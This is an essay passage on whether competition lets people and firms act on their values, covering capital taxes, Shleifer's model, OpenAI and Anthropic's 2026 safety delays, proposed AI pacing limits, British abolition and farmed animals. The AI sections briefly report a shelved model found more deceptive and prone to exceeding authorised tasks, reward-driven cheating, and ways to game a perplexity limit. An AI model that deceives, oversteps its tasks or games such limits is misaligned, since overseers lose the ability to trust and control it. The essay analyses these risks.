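A tax that takes the same percentage of everyone's wealth slows all savers equally, so the most patient would still end up owning nearly everything. To prevent that, a tax has to take a larger percentage of large fortunes. In the example with discount rates one percentage point apart, an extra 1% a year would be enough. Trammell and Patel call for a global and highly progressive tax on capital. They also suggest making individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth, as foundations must, so that nobody can get ahead by saving more. This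 rule would also limit altruists who wanted to wait to spend their money.

Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, find gentler ways to prevent complete concentration of capital. In their model, new people keep arriving without capital. By issuing debt, taxing wages or subsidising capital, a government can move this economy from one where only the most patient own capital to one where others own some too.

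Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital. Savers insist on a certain return after tax, so they would invest less until returns before tax rose enough to provide it. Workers would then have fewer machines and earn lower wages. This is a serious harm while most people live on wages. If they no longer do, the tax would still slow growth, but its revenue could also be their main source of income.

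A tax on capital would be difficult to collect, because capital can move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor who has equal amounts in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment into the other. With a 5% return, it takes nearly a decade before the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the other, but with a 100% return it takes less than a year. They still think redistribution should be easier than today as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard.

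However, *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that democracy might not last if states stop needing people. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, who apparently co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects AI systems to end up with nearly all the capital because they will understand new kinds of assets better than human owners do. In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Trammell and Patel for relying on assumptions that are unlikely to hold, though he agrees that Piketty was wrong about the past. Their forecast requires a world stable enough for families to pass on their wealth for a very long time. Few property rights have lasted the 460 years that the patient savers needed just to reach half.

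An early lock-in could make property that secure, but it might also come too soon for patience to matter. If governments or companies divided up the galaxies 20 years after full automation, in proportion to wealth, the patient savers in the example would get 1.2% of them. They could increase that share later only if the other owners were free to sell and wanted something the savers had.

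## Can competing companies afford to act on their values?

Companies provide a quicker test than savers of whether competition lets people act on their values. A company that turns down a profitable practice on moral grounds can lose its customers within months, while a saver who gives money away falls behind other savers over centuries.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how a practice that most people condemn can spread even if nobody is unusually greedy. He assumes that a firm's owner cares about behaving ethically, but that ethical behaviour is a *normal good*, meaning that people buy less of it when their income falls. When a rival cuts costs unethically, prices fall and so does the owner's income, which makes her less willing to pay for ethical behaviour.

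Shleifer's first example is child labour. Suppose a pair of shoes sells for $12 and costs $10 to make with adult workers or $8 with children. An owner who hires only adults on principle earns $2 a pair and gives up another $2. Then a rival hires children and cuts the price to $9. He still earns $1 a pair, but she would lose $1 at that price, so she has to hire children or close. Shleifer adds that families also compete. If some parents get ahead by sending their children to work, their neighbours come under pressure to do the same.

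Corruption can spread in the same way. An importer who bribes an official to reduce his tariffs can pass the saving on to customers, and his competitors then have to bribe someone too. But if the official demands a bribe for a permit the importer was entitled to, the bribe raises the importer's costs and gives him a reason to report it.

### Who can pay for principles

Shleifer doubts that consumers will solve the problem, because "in the short run people want cheaper shoes". Protests work better against firms that earn *rents*, which are profits above what they need to stay in business. His example is Nike, which can charge extra for its name. If a famous brand sold the $10 shoes for $30, it would earn $20 a pair with adult workers and $22 with children, so refusing to employ children would cost it only 9% of its profit. Most firms don't earn such rents. Governments can ban a practice, but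 Shleifer expects them to struggle where enforcement is weak and the practice saves money.

He is still optimistic about the long run. Competition makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour, through what they buy and the laws they enforce. He also cites Benjamin Friedman's argument that growth makes people's ethical views less tribal.

Growth doesn't give a shoemaker in a crowded market any more surplus profit, so her customers and her government have to pay for her to act ethically. Whether they can afford to depends on how the cost grows as they get richer. An extra $2 for shoes matters very little to someone who is ten times richer. But if acting ethically means giving up a fixed share of output, or growing more slowly than a rival, the cost doesn't shrink relative to income as people get richer.

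Evidence on child labour fits the optimistic half fairly well. Edmonds and Pavcnik's *International Trade and Child Labor* found that countries that trade more have less child labour. In an average country, 10% more trade went with about 7% less child labour. Most of this seems to be because countries that trade more are also richer. But if foreign competition usually drove children into work, countries that trade more should have had more child labour.

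Some firms may even profit from their principles. In *Abstinence from Child Labor and Profit Seeking*, Davies models two firms whose customers differ in how much they care about child labour. If only one firm avoids child labour, the two no longer sell quite the same product, so they compete less on price and both earn more. Davies uses this to explain why firms that avoid child labour don't support banning imports from rivals that use it.

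### Do markets change people's values?

Shleifer's shoemaker keeps her values but can't afford to act on them. Markets might also weaken the values themselves. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in *Morals and Markets* (2013) by offering people in Germany a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would normally have died, and the experimenters paid to keep the spared ones alive. Of the people who decided alone, 46% took the money. Other participants were either sellers, who each had a mouse, or buyers, who could bargain with sellers over how to divide €20. If they made a deal, the mouse died. When one seller bargained with one buyer, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, compared with 76% in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

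But the traders played several rounds, while the people who decided alone chose only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir had people decide repeatedly both inside and outside a market. Behaviour became less moral with repetition in both settings, and the researchers found no separate effect of the market.

In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues ran 45 experiments, designed by different research teams, on about 18,000 people. On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, but the results varied a lot between designs. This effect is much weaker than the mouse experiment suggested. But none of the participants could go bankrupt, so the experiments don't test Shleifer's claim that principled firms will have to give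 in or close.

### OpenAI's change of structure

AI companies compete for researchers, computing power, customers and investment, and some of their founders promised to put the public interest ahead of profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly so that it would not have to earn a return for investors. It raised roughly $130 million in donations, far less than it expected to need for computing and salaries, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment. The nonprofit controlled this company and would receive any profits above a ceiling on investors' returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in.

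In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days, Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without staff.

A year later OpenAI proposed to remove the ceilings and end the nonprofit's control, saying that investors wouldn't provide so much money without ordinary shares. When SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, it kept the right to provide less if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. Shleifer describes similar pressure during the technology bubble of the late 1990s, when companies that refused to inflate their reported profits had to pay more for capital. But after public criticism and talks with the attorneys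 general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to drop part of its proposal and leave the nonprofit in control.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the Foundation is a less independent check than its powers suggest.

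OpenAI set ceilings on investors' returns in case AI made it fantastically rich, so removing them matters most if that happens. Suppose the ceilings added up to $1 trillion and the company eventually paid out $10 trillion. The nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old structure. With 26% of the shares, it would now get $2.6 trillion, leaving aside its right to more shares. If the company paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure and would now get $260 billion.

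### Holding back in late 2026

OpenAI has also turned down some revenue for the sake of safety. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went without a new flagship for only weeks. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what the company called a "real competitive cost".

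In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that his company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Pretraining* is the first main stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

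Anthropic's delay of its large training run may have done very little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), so its researchers can still improve their methods.

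Anthropic has made a less conspicuous promise that could matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

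Better protection against theft could make the six-week delay valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. But the estimate also makes the sacrifice look smaller, because if Anthropic's own progress slipped by days, it gave up much less than six weeks of its lead.

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record share offering that month, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought, as the newsletter Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*. The newsletter also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or see when training begins. Anthropic's prospectus had already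 listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The company was postponing a future product while it kept selling its current ones, and it released new models on September 22 and November 9.

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such steps, in what he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this can have good effects. But he objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so encourages its rivals to build more powerful AI faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension, and also writes that nobody should rely solely on large technology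 companies regulating themselves.

### Trying to agree on limits

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways of slowing the whole field. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If every company would prefer a slower pace but none will risk slowing down first, their competition is negative-sum.

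On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

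They suggest using *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain about what comes next as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the *loss*. Lower is better for both measures.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the offer and published his own company's figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that a limit on loss would have serious drawbacks. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and this can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

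| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they could have built o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5. Such a limit would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which poorly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

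Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities suggest, so it could stay within the limit. They still think the proposal would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. Kaplan prefers to combine several checks, including tests of finished models, external auditors working inside the companies and a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one.

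The companies would also need a way to check that their rivals were complying. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the OpenAI proposal doesn't settle where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants Congress to put such rules into law and let the government block dangerous models.

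Even a company willing to be examined has reasons to withhold evidence. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster.

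Agreements between companies may also be illegal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. On September 18, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

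The subscribers would have to prove that the companies had an agreement, since a company may choose to slow down on its own. If there was an agreement, good intentions might not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price, rejecting their defence that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Kaplan says that under OpenAI's proposal, each company would adopt the limits individually. That is probably safer in court than a contract, but it also lets each company abandon the limits when they become expensive.

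### How far a lead stretches

OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Nike than like a shoemaker in a crowded market. Both had products in strong demand, investors willing to wait, and a position near the front of the field. But a company that uses part of its lead for one delay can't use that part again for another. Suppose a company is three months ahead and loses a day of its lead for each day it waits. It could delay twice by six weeks and still be slightly ahead. If it built six models a year and waited 14 days after each, it would use up 84 days, nearly its whole lead, in the first year. A company with no lead would fall behind under either plan unless its rivals waited too.

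The restraint in these cases was also easier than charity. A company that sells a deceptive model may lose customers, and one that lets thieves copy its model has given away its main asset. Some of what these companies did for safety was good business, so it is weak evidence of whether they would give up profit to help people who could never repay them. In Davies's model, a firm that profits from its principles does not want them imposed on its rivals. Amodei does want a law that would bind his rivals, which suggests that restraint costs Anthropic some profit, though a leading company might also want such a law because it expects the law to burden others more.

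All of this happened within a few years, in one very fast-growing industry. Hanson's settlers face competition for thousands of generations, long enough for a tiny disadvantage to ruin them, and power-maximising rivals would have no interest in a common limit. Even in the next few years, companies may need to slow down for longer than any lead allows. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, while Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If both are right, an American company could use up its country's entire lead and still need an agreement that included China.

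## British abolition of slavery: moral conviction against economic interest

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 without first getting its main rivals to agree to do the same, and for decades it lost business to them. Over the next sixty years it bribed, threatened and occasionally attacked other countries to make them end their slave trades too. People who think moral belief can redirect an economy cite this case more than any other, and it poses a problem for Barnett's claim that economic forces have outweighed moral reasoning in history.

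### From the sugar boycott to cheap sugar

By the 1780s most Britons disapproved of slavery, but hardly any did anything about it. This changed after 1787, when a committee in London began to organise opposition to the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, count 519 petitions to Parliament in 1791 and 1792, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the country's adult men.

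In the same years many families stopped buying West Indian sugar. William Fox calculated in a pamphlet that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or death by going without it for 21 months. Thomas Clarkson, one of the campaign's organisers, estimated that 300,000 people had given up sugar, which would be about 3% of the population. The boycott faded after a few years, and the slave trade continued.

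The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade by 1796, but the House of Lords stalled. The French Revolution then made almost any reform look dangerous, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. The navy began to patrol the African coast for slave ships. In 1833 Parliament passed an act to free about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean, and voted £20 million in compensation to their owners. The freed people received nothing and had to keep working for the same owners as "apprentices" until another petition campaign ended apprenticeship in 1838.

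In 1846 Parliament passed an act to phase out the extra tariff on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Four years later, MPs defeated a motion to withdraw the African patrols.

### Was slavery already failing?

Eric Williams, a historian and later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped pay for the Industrial Revolution, and that Britain abolished slavery once its industrialists no longer needed it. By then, in his account, the sugar colonies were in decline. They grew more sugar than they could sell at a profit, and tariffs forced British consumers to buy it even though other countries' sugar was cheaper. Between 1799 and 1807, owners abandoned 65 plantations in Jamaica, and courts sold another 32 to pay debts. Williams accepted that many campaigners were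 sincere but thought historians had greatly exaggerated their importance.

Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), whose title refers to Britain killing off a healthy part of its own economy. The trade figures support him. According to Kaufmann and Pape, who draw partly on his work, British ships carried 52% of the people taken across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07. Drescher also argued, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, that naval power and wartime conquests had given Britain the chance of a near-monopoly of the slave trade. The decline came after the ban. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave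 economies more than tripled.

Record output doesn't by itself refute Williams, since it might have caused a glut, and Jamaican planters could go bankrupt during a boom. But a glut gave Parliament a reason to limit new plantations, which it could have done by keeping slave ships out of recently captured colonies. It took roughly that step in 1806 and then went much further. The war had also closed much of Europe to British sugar, so ministers could expect sales to recover in peacetime. Kaufmann and Pape describe the claim that slavery was in decline as discredited, but the New York Review of Books essay notes that neither Drescher nor his supporters have explained why so many people at the time believed it. The planters' bankruptcies are probably part of the reason.

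The planters' economic weakness explains more about the abolition of slavery in 1833 than about the 1807 ban on the slave trade. By 1833 they were poorer, and their committed supporters in the Commons had fallen from between 20 and 36 around the turn of the century to between 12 and 19. But the 1807 ban had helped to weaken the planters, so their weakness was partly a result of the earlier moral campaign.

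### What slavery added to British wealth

Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, test Williams's claim about industry by comparing places within Britain. They use records of the £20 million compensation to identify who owned slaves and where those owners lived. They then use the weather to separate the effect of slave wealth from other causes of local prosperity. When bad winds lengthened the Atlantic crossing, more captives died, and traders who lost money were less likely to stay in the business. Places whose traders had better weather ended up with more slave wealth, and by the 1830s they also had more cotton mills and fewer farm workers.

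Heblich and colleagues then use a model to estimate how much poorer Britain would have been in 1833 without slavery. They find that slave wealth had raised national income by 3.5%, or about a decade's growth at the time. It had raised the income of capital owners by 11%, and total income in the places most involved in slavery by more than 40%. Older estimates of slavery's profits vary widely. The usual figure for the slave trade alone is about 0.5% of GDP, one economist put the profits from owning slaves at about 5%, and some historians think the planters barely covered their costs.

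These results give moderate support to Williams's account of the Industrial Revolution, but they make his account of abolition harder to believe, because the more Britain gained from slavery, the more it risked by giving it up. However, slavery lowered landowners' income by slightly under 1% in the model, because workers left farms for factories. Landowners dominated Parliament, so many MPs may have had little to lose by voting with their consciences. They could not have known this figure, though, and some owned plantations.

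### The estimate of 1.8%

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78% of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. They break this down as follows:

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave-trading business, including goods sold to slavers | 0.55% |
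| Fewer exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Fewer exports to Britain's own West Indian colonies | 0.54% |
| Business lost by ships that carried sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

The rows add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the row for exports to West Africa. Perhaps Kaufmann and Pape left that row out of the total because British goods sold in West Africa were often used to buy slaves, and the row above may already include those exports.

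The compensation row can be checked against the national debt, which they put at £800 million, or about 225% of a year's national income. That implies an annual income of about £356 million. The £20 million in compensation was therefore 5.6% of one year's income, or 0.09% a year over sixty years.

The larger rows are more doubtful. They consist mostly of business that Britain would have done if it had kept slavery and the slave trade, and the article doesn't show how its authors calculated them. Lost sales can overstate lost income, because a ship that no longer carries sugar can carry something else. An average of 0.55% over sixty years also implies that the slave trade would have kept pace with a British economy that more than doubled in size.

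Tariffs that favoured colonial sugar cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Those eleven years alone would account for roughly the whole amount in the sugar-price row. Only part of this cost was a moral sacrifice, because Britain had favoured its colonies' sugar since long before abolition, and the tariffs protected the planters' profits as well as the campaigners' principles.

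The 1.8% is therefore better read as a high estimate of the economic cost. The government spent 0.14% of national income on patrols, diplomacy and compensation. Kaufmann and Pape contrast their total with the 0.23% that rich countries gave between 1975 and 1996 in untied aid, which the recipient need not spend in the donor country. If we compare only government spending, the campaign against slavery cost less than aid.

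Abolition also harmed Britain in ways the table doesn't show. About 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease, and many of them were sailors off West Africa. Britain's searches of foreign ships angered France and the United States, and there was a war scare with the Americans in 1841.

Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because it was the most expensive international moral effort they knew of in modern history. Even on their figures, it took only about 2% of national income, yet they credit British efforts with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade. Someone who correctly predicted in 1800 that moral aims would take only a small share of Britain's resources would still have missed one of the most important changes of the century.

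### Why people were willing to pay

The campaign's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Some of them openly accepted that abolition could bring economic losses. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, wrote in 1774 that if nobody but slaves could work the sugar islands, "it were better that all those islands should remain uncultivated forever". In 1789, a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

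Kaufmann and Pape don't think this willingness came mainly from concern for Africans. Many Dissenters believed that God punishes nations for their sins, and some took the loss of the American colonies as a sign that the punishment had begun. They also saw the planters as allies of the bishops and aristocrats who restricted their own religious freedom. Ending slavery was part of their effort to reform England morally. The Dissenters had little respect for African cultures and wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and obedient workers.

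Fighting slavery for these reasons was a moral aim, but only partly altruistic, since someone who frees slaves to save her country from God's anger is also protecting herself and her family. The motive was also fragile, because it depended on a belief about how God treats nations. A very persuasive adviser who talked the Dissenters out of that belief might have greatly weakened the campaign.

The Dissenters also had political luck. Their three largest groups made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% in the mid-1830s. But the Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to more of the middle class, and Dissenters were then about 21% of the electorate. The gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than their share. In 1841 the government fell after it proposed lower tariffs on foreign sugar and 33 of its own MPs deserted it over the slave trade.

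Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite bills. The antislavery MPs agreed on little besides slavery, so they had few other votes to offer. The parties gave them what they wanted to gain respectability and, later, to avoid losing Dissenting voters. Unlike in the moral trades Ord describes, the antislavery MPs refused to compromise and got their way because the parties needed them.

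Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of how MPs voted on ending the naval patrols against the slave trade. The study found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the trade, was the dominant reason for keeping the patrols. The blogger says he normally looks for self-interest behind political decisions. An MP's vote may reflect his constituents' convictions as much as his own, but either way the patrols continued mainly for moral reasons.

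### What Britons kept buying

Just before the 1846 act, Britain charged a duty of 63 shillings a hundredweight on slave-grown foreign sugar and 14 shillings on sugar from its colonies, a difference of about fivepence a pound. As the duties fell, the average Briton's annual sugar consumption rose from less than 20 pounds in the early 1840s to about 30 in the 1850s.

Planters in Brazil and Cuba expanded to meet the demand. By the late 1840s slave traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the peak in the 1780s, and Kaufmann and Pape attribute this largely to the 1846 act. British taxpayers paid for about thirty warships to intercept slave ships while British shoppers bought the sugar that sustained the trade. Supporters of the act also had a moral argument, since expensive sugar hurt the British poor in a decade of hunger. In 1850 the British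 navy entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil finally enforced its own ban on importing slaves, though slavery continued there until 1888.

Emancipation did not end the demand for cheap labour in the British colonies. Many freed people left the plantations when they could. Over the following decades, planters brought more than 400,000 workers from India to the British Caribbean under contracts that made it a crime to leave.

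Cotton is harder to reconcile with the power of moral conviction. Britain imported about 300 million pounds of raw cotton in 1833 and nearly 1.4 billion in 1860. By then about 80% came from the United States, where slaves grew most of it, and cotton goods made up over a third of British exports. The number of enslaved Americans roughly doubled over the same period, to almost four million. Some campaigners sold clothes made from cotton grown by free workers, but few people bought them.

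Free-riding is part of the explanation, since one family's boycott changes almost nothing. But Parliament could have taxed slave-grown cotton, as it had slave-grown sugar, and it didn't. Hundreds of thousands of British workers depended on the mills, and no other country could supply enough cotton to replace America's. Moral belief overcame economic interest when the costs were moderate and fell largely on planters overseas, but it had much less effect when they would have fallen on Britain's largest export industry.

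### Would slavery have ended anyway?

In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why Britons who had long disliked slavery began to campaign against it only in the 1780s. He gives much of the credit to the American Revolution. Losing the colonies made Britons question the moral standing of their empire, and opposing the slave trade became a way to restore it. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, the campaigners would also have faced a much larger bloc of slaveholders.

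In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill draws on Brown's work and traces the movement back to a small number of Quakers. He points out that the Netherlands, which was also rich and commercial, had no comparable popular campaign. He concludes that economic progress did not make abolition inevitable, and takes seriously the possibility that slavery could have remained widespread to this day. Kaufmann and Pape give American Quakers a smaller role. They agree that Wesley borrowed from one Quaker's book, but think the British movement owed very little to foreigners after 1783.

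Chance affected the timing of abolition. In 1796 a bill to abolish the slave trade failed in the Commons by 74 votes to 70, while several of its supporters were out of town or at a new comic opera. British ships were carrying about 40,000 captives a year, so ending the trade that year would have spared more than 400,000 people by 1807.

But an accident that delays a reform by eleven years doesn't show that the reform might never have happened. Other countries' decisions are better evidence, but they support the idea that abolition was coming anyway less than they first seem to, because they were not all independent. Denmark decided in 1792 to leave the slave trade, and the United States banned imports of slaves from 1808, but Danish ministers expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then put pressure on smaller countries. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a growing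 international consensus against slavery from the mid-1840s, along with a system of treaties that states could enforce by military means. Forethought counts the spread of abolition under British pressure among its examples of moral agreement that doesn't come from independent reflection. Abolition could also be undone, as when France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802.

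The best argument that slavery would have ended anyway is that industrial societies may favour egalitarian values because those values help their economies grow. Forethought mentions this as one possible explanation of moral progress in general, and notes that it offers little reassurance about the future. If people adopted better values because those values made human labour more productive, the pressure to keep them could disappear once human labour has no economic value. If abolition instead depended on luck, we can't count on similar luck again.

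### Slaves who could rebel and minds that may not

Enslaved people did much to end slavery themselves. The revolt that began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, destroyed the most profitable sugar colony in the world and created an independent state. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published an autobiography in 1789 that made the case against slavery to British readers. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people joined a revolt that began in December 1831. Militias led by planters killed hundreds of people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches and tried to court-martial two missionaries. News of these reprisals disgusted much of the British public shortly before the elections that produced an antislavery majority.

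Animals can't organise a revolt or write a book, and digital minds designed never to complain wouldn't do so either. Forethought adds that people could design them to enjoy their servitude. If they did enjoy it, philosophers would disagree about whether anyone had wronged them. If they suffered but had been trained to say they were content, they couldn't testify to their suffering as Equiano did. Campaigners would have to rely on indirect evidence about what goes on inside them, and owners would have an interest in disputing it.

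British campaigners could also put pressure on their rulers in ways that may not work after transformative AI. In 1833 they collected nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters, from a public that had recently rioted for parliamentary reform. Ministers had good reason to keep the public content. If states stop needing workers and taxpayers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, governments will have much less reason to respond to petitions.

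The sacrifice required after transformative AI could also differ in size from Britain's. Britain's slaves worked thousands of miles away, and most of its economy could manage without them. In the American South, slaves were about a third of the population and a large part of their owners' wealth, and it took a civil war to free them. If digital minds that suffer do nearly all the world's work, rich countries will be more like the South than like Britain. But if engineers can prevent the suffering by adding 1% to the cost of each system, reform might be no more expensive than the campaign against the slave trade.

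Faster growth would at least make it easier to compensate owners. The £20 million equalled nearly three years of economic growth at 2% a year. At 18% a year, the same share of national income would equal less than four months of growth.

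## Farmed animals: what people vote for and what they buy

Farmed animals can't buy, vote or protest, so how they live depends on what people will give up for them. People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, roughly eleven for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). That was 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. The total leaves out fish, which would more than double it according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*, and the male chicks that egg producers kill because they can't lay eggs. Green Queen reports an estimate that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms.

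People eat more meat as they get richer, up to a point. Over the past 60 years, the average person's yearly consumption of poultry rose from about 3 kg to 17 kg and of pork from 8 kg to 14 kg, while other meats changed little, according to Sentient Media's *How many animals are killed for food every day*. The OECD's *Emerging economies to drive animal food production growth* forecasts that people in lower-middle-income countries will get 24% more calories from meat, dairy and fish over ten years, compared with 6% worldwide. In rich countries, consumption is levelling off. The OECD's *Meat* attributes this to ageing populations, expensive red meat, and concern about health, the environment and animal welfare. Appetite also limits how much people eat, however rich they are.

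The OECD expects poultry to make up about two-thirds of the extra meat people eat by 2035. One cow supplies as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, so someone who switches from beef to chicken to save money or protect the climate causes many more animals to be raised and killed.

### The gap between votes and purchases

Most people say they disapprove of how farmers keep these animals. The Humane League, a charity that campaigns against cages, reports in its press release *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) that 85% of American adults find it unacceptable to cage hens. In an EU survey cited in Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026), 89% agreed that farm imports should meet the EU's own standards on the environment, animal welfare and labour. Yet the EU's egg imports grew from about €40 million in 2021 to €336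 million in 2025, and around nine in ten of those eggs came from caged hens.

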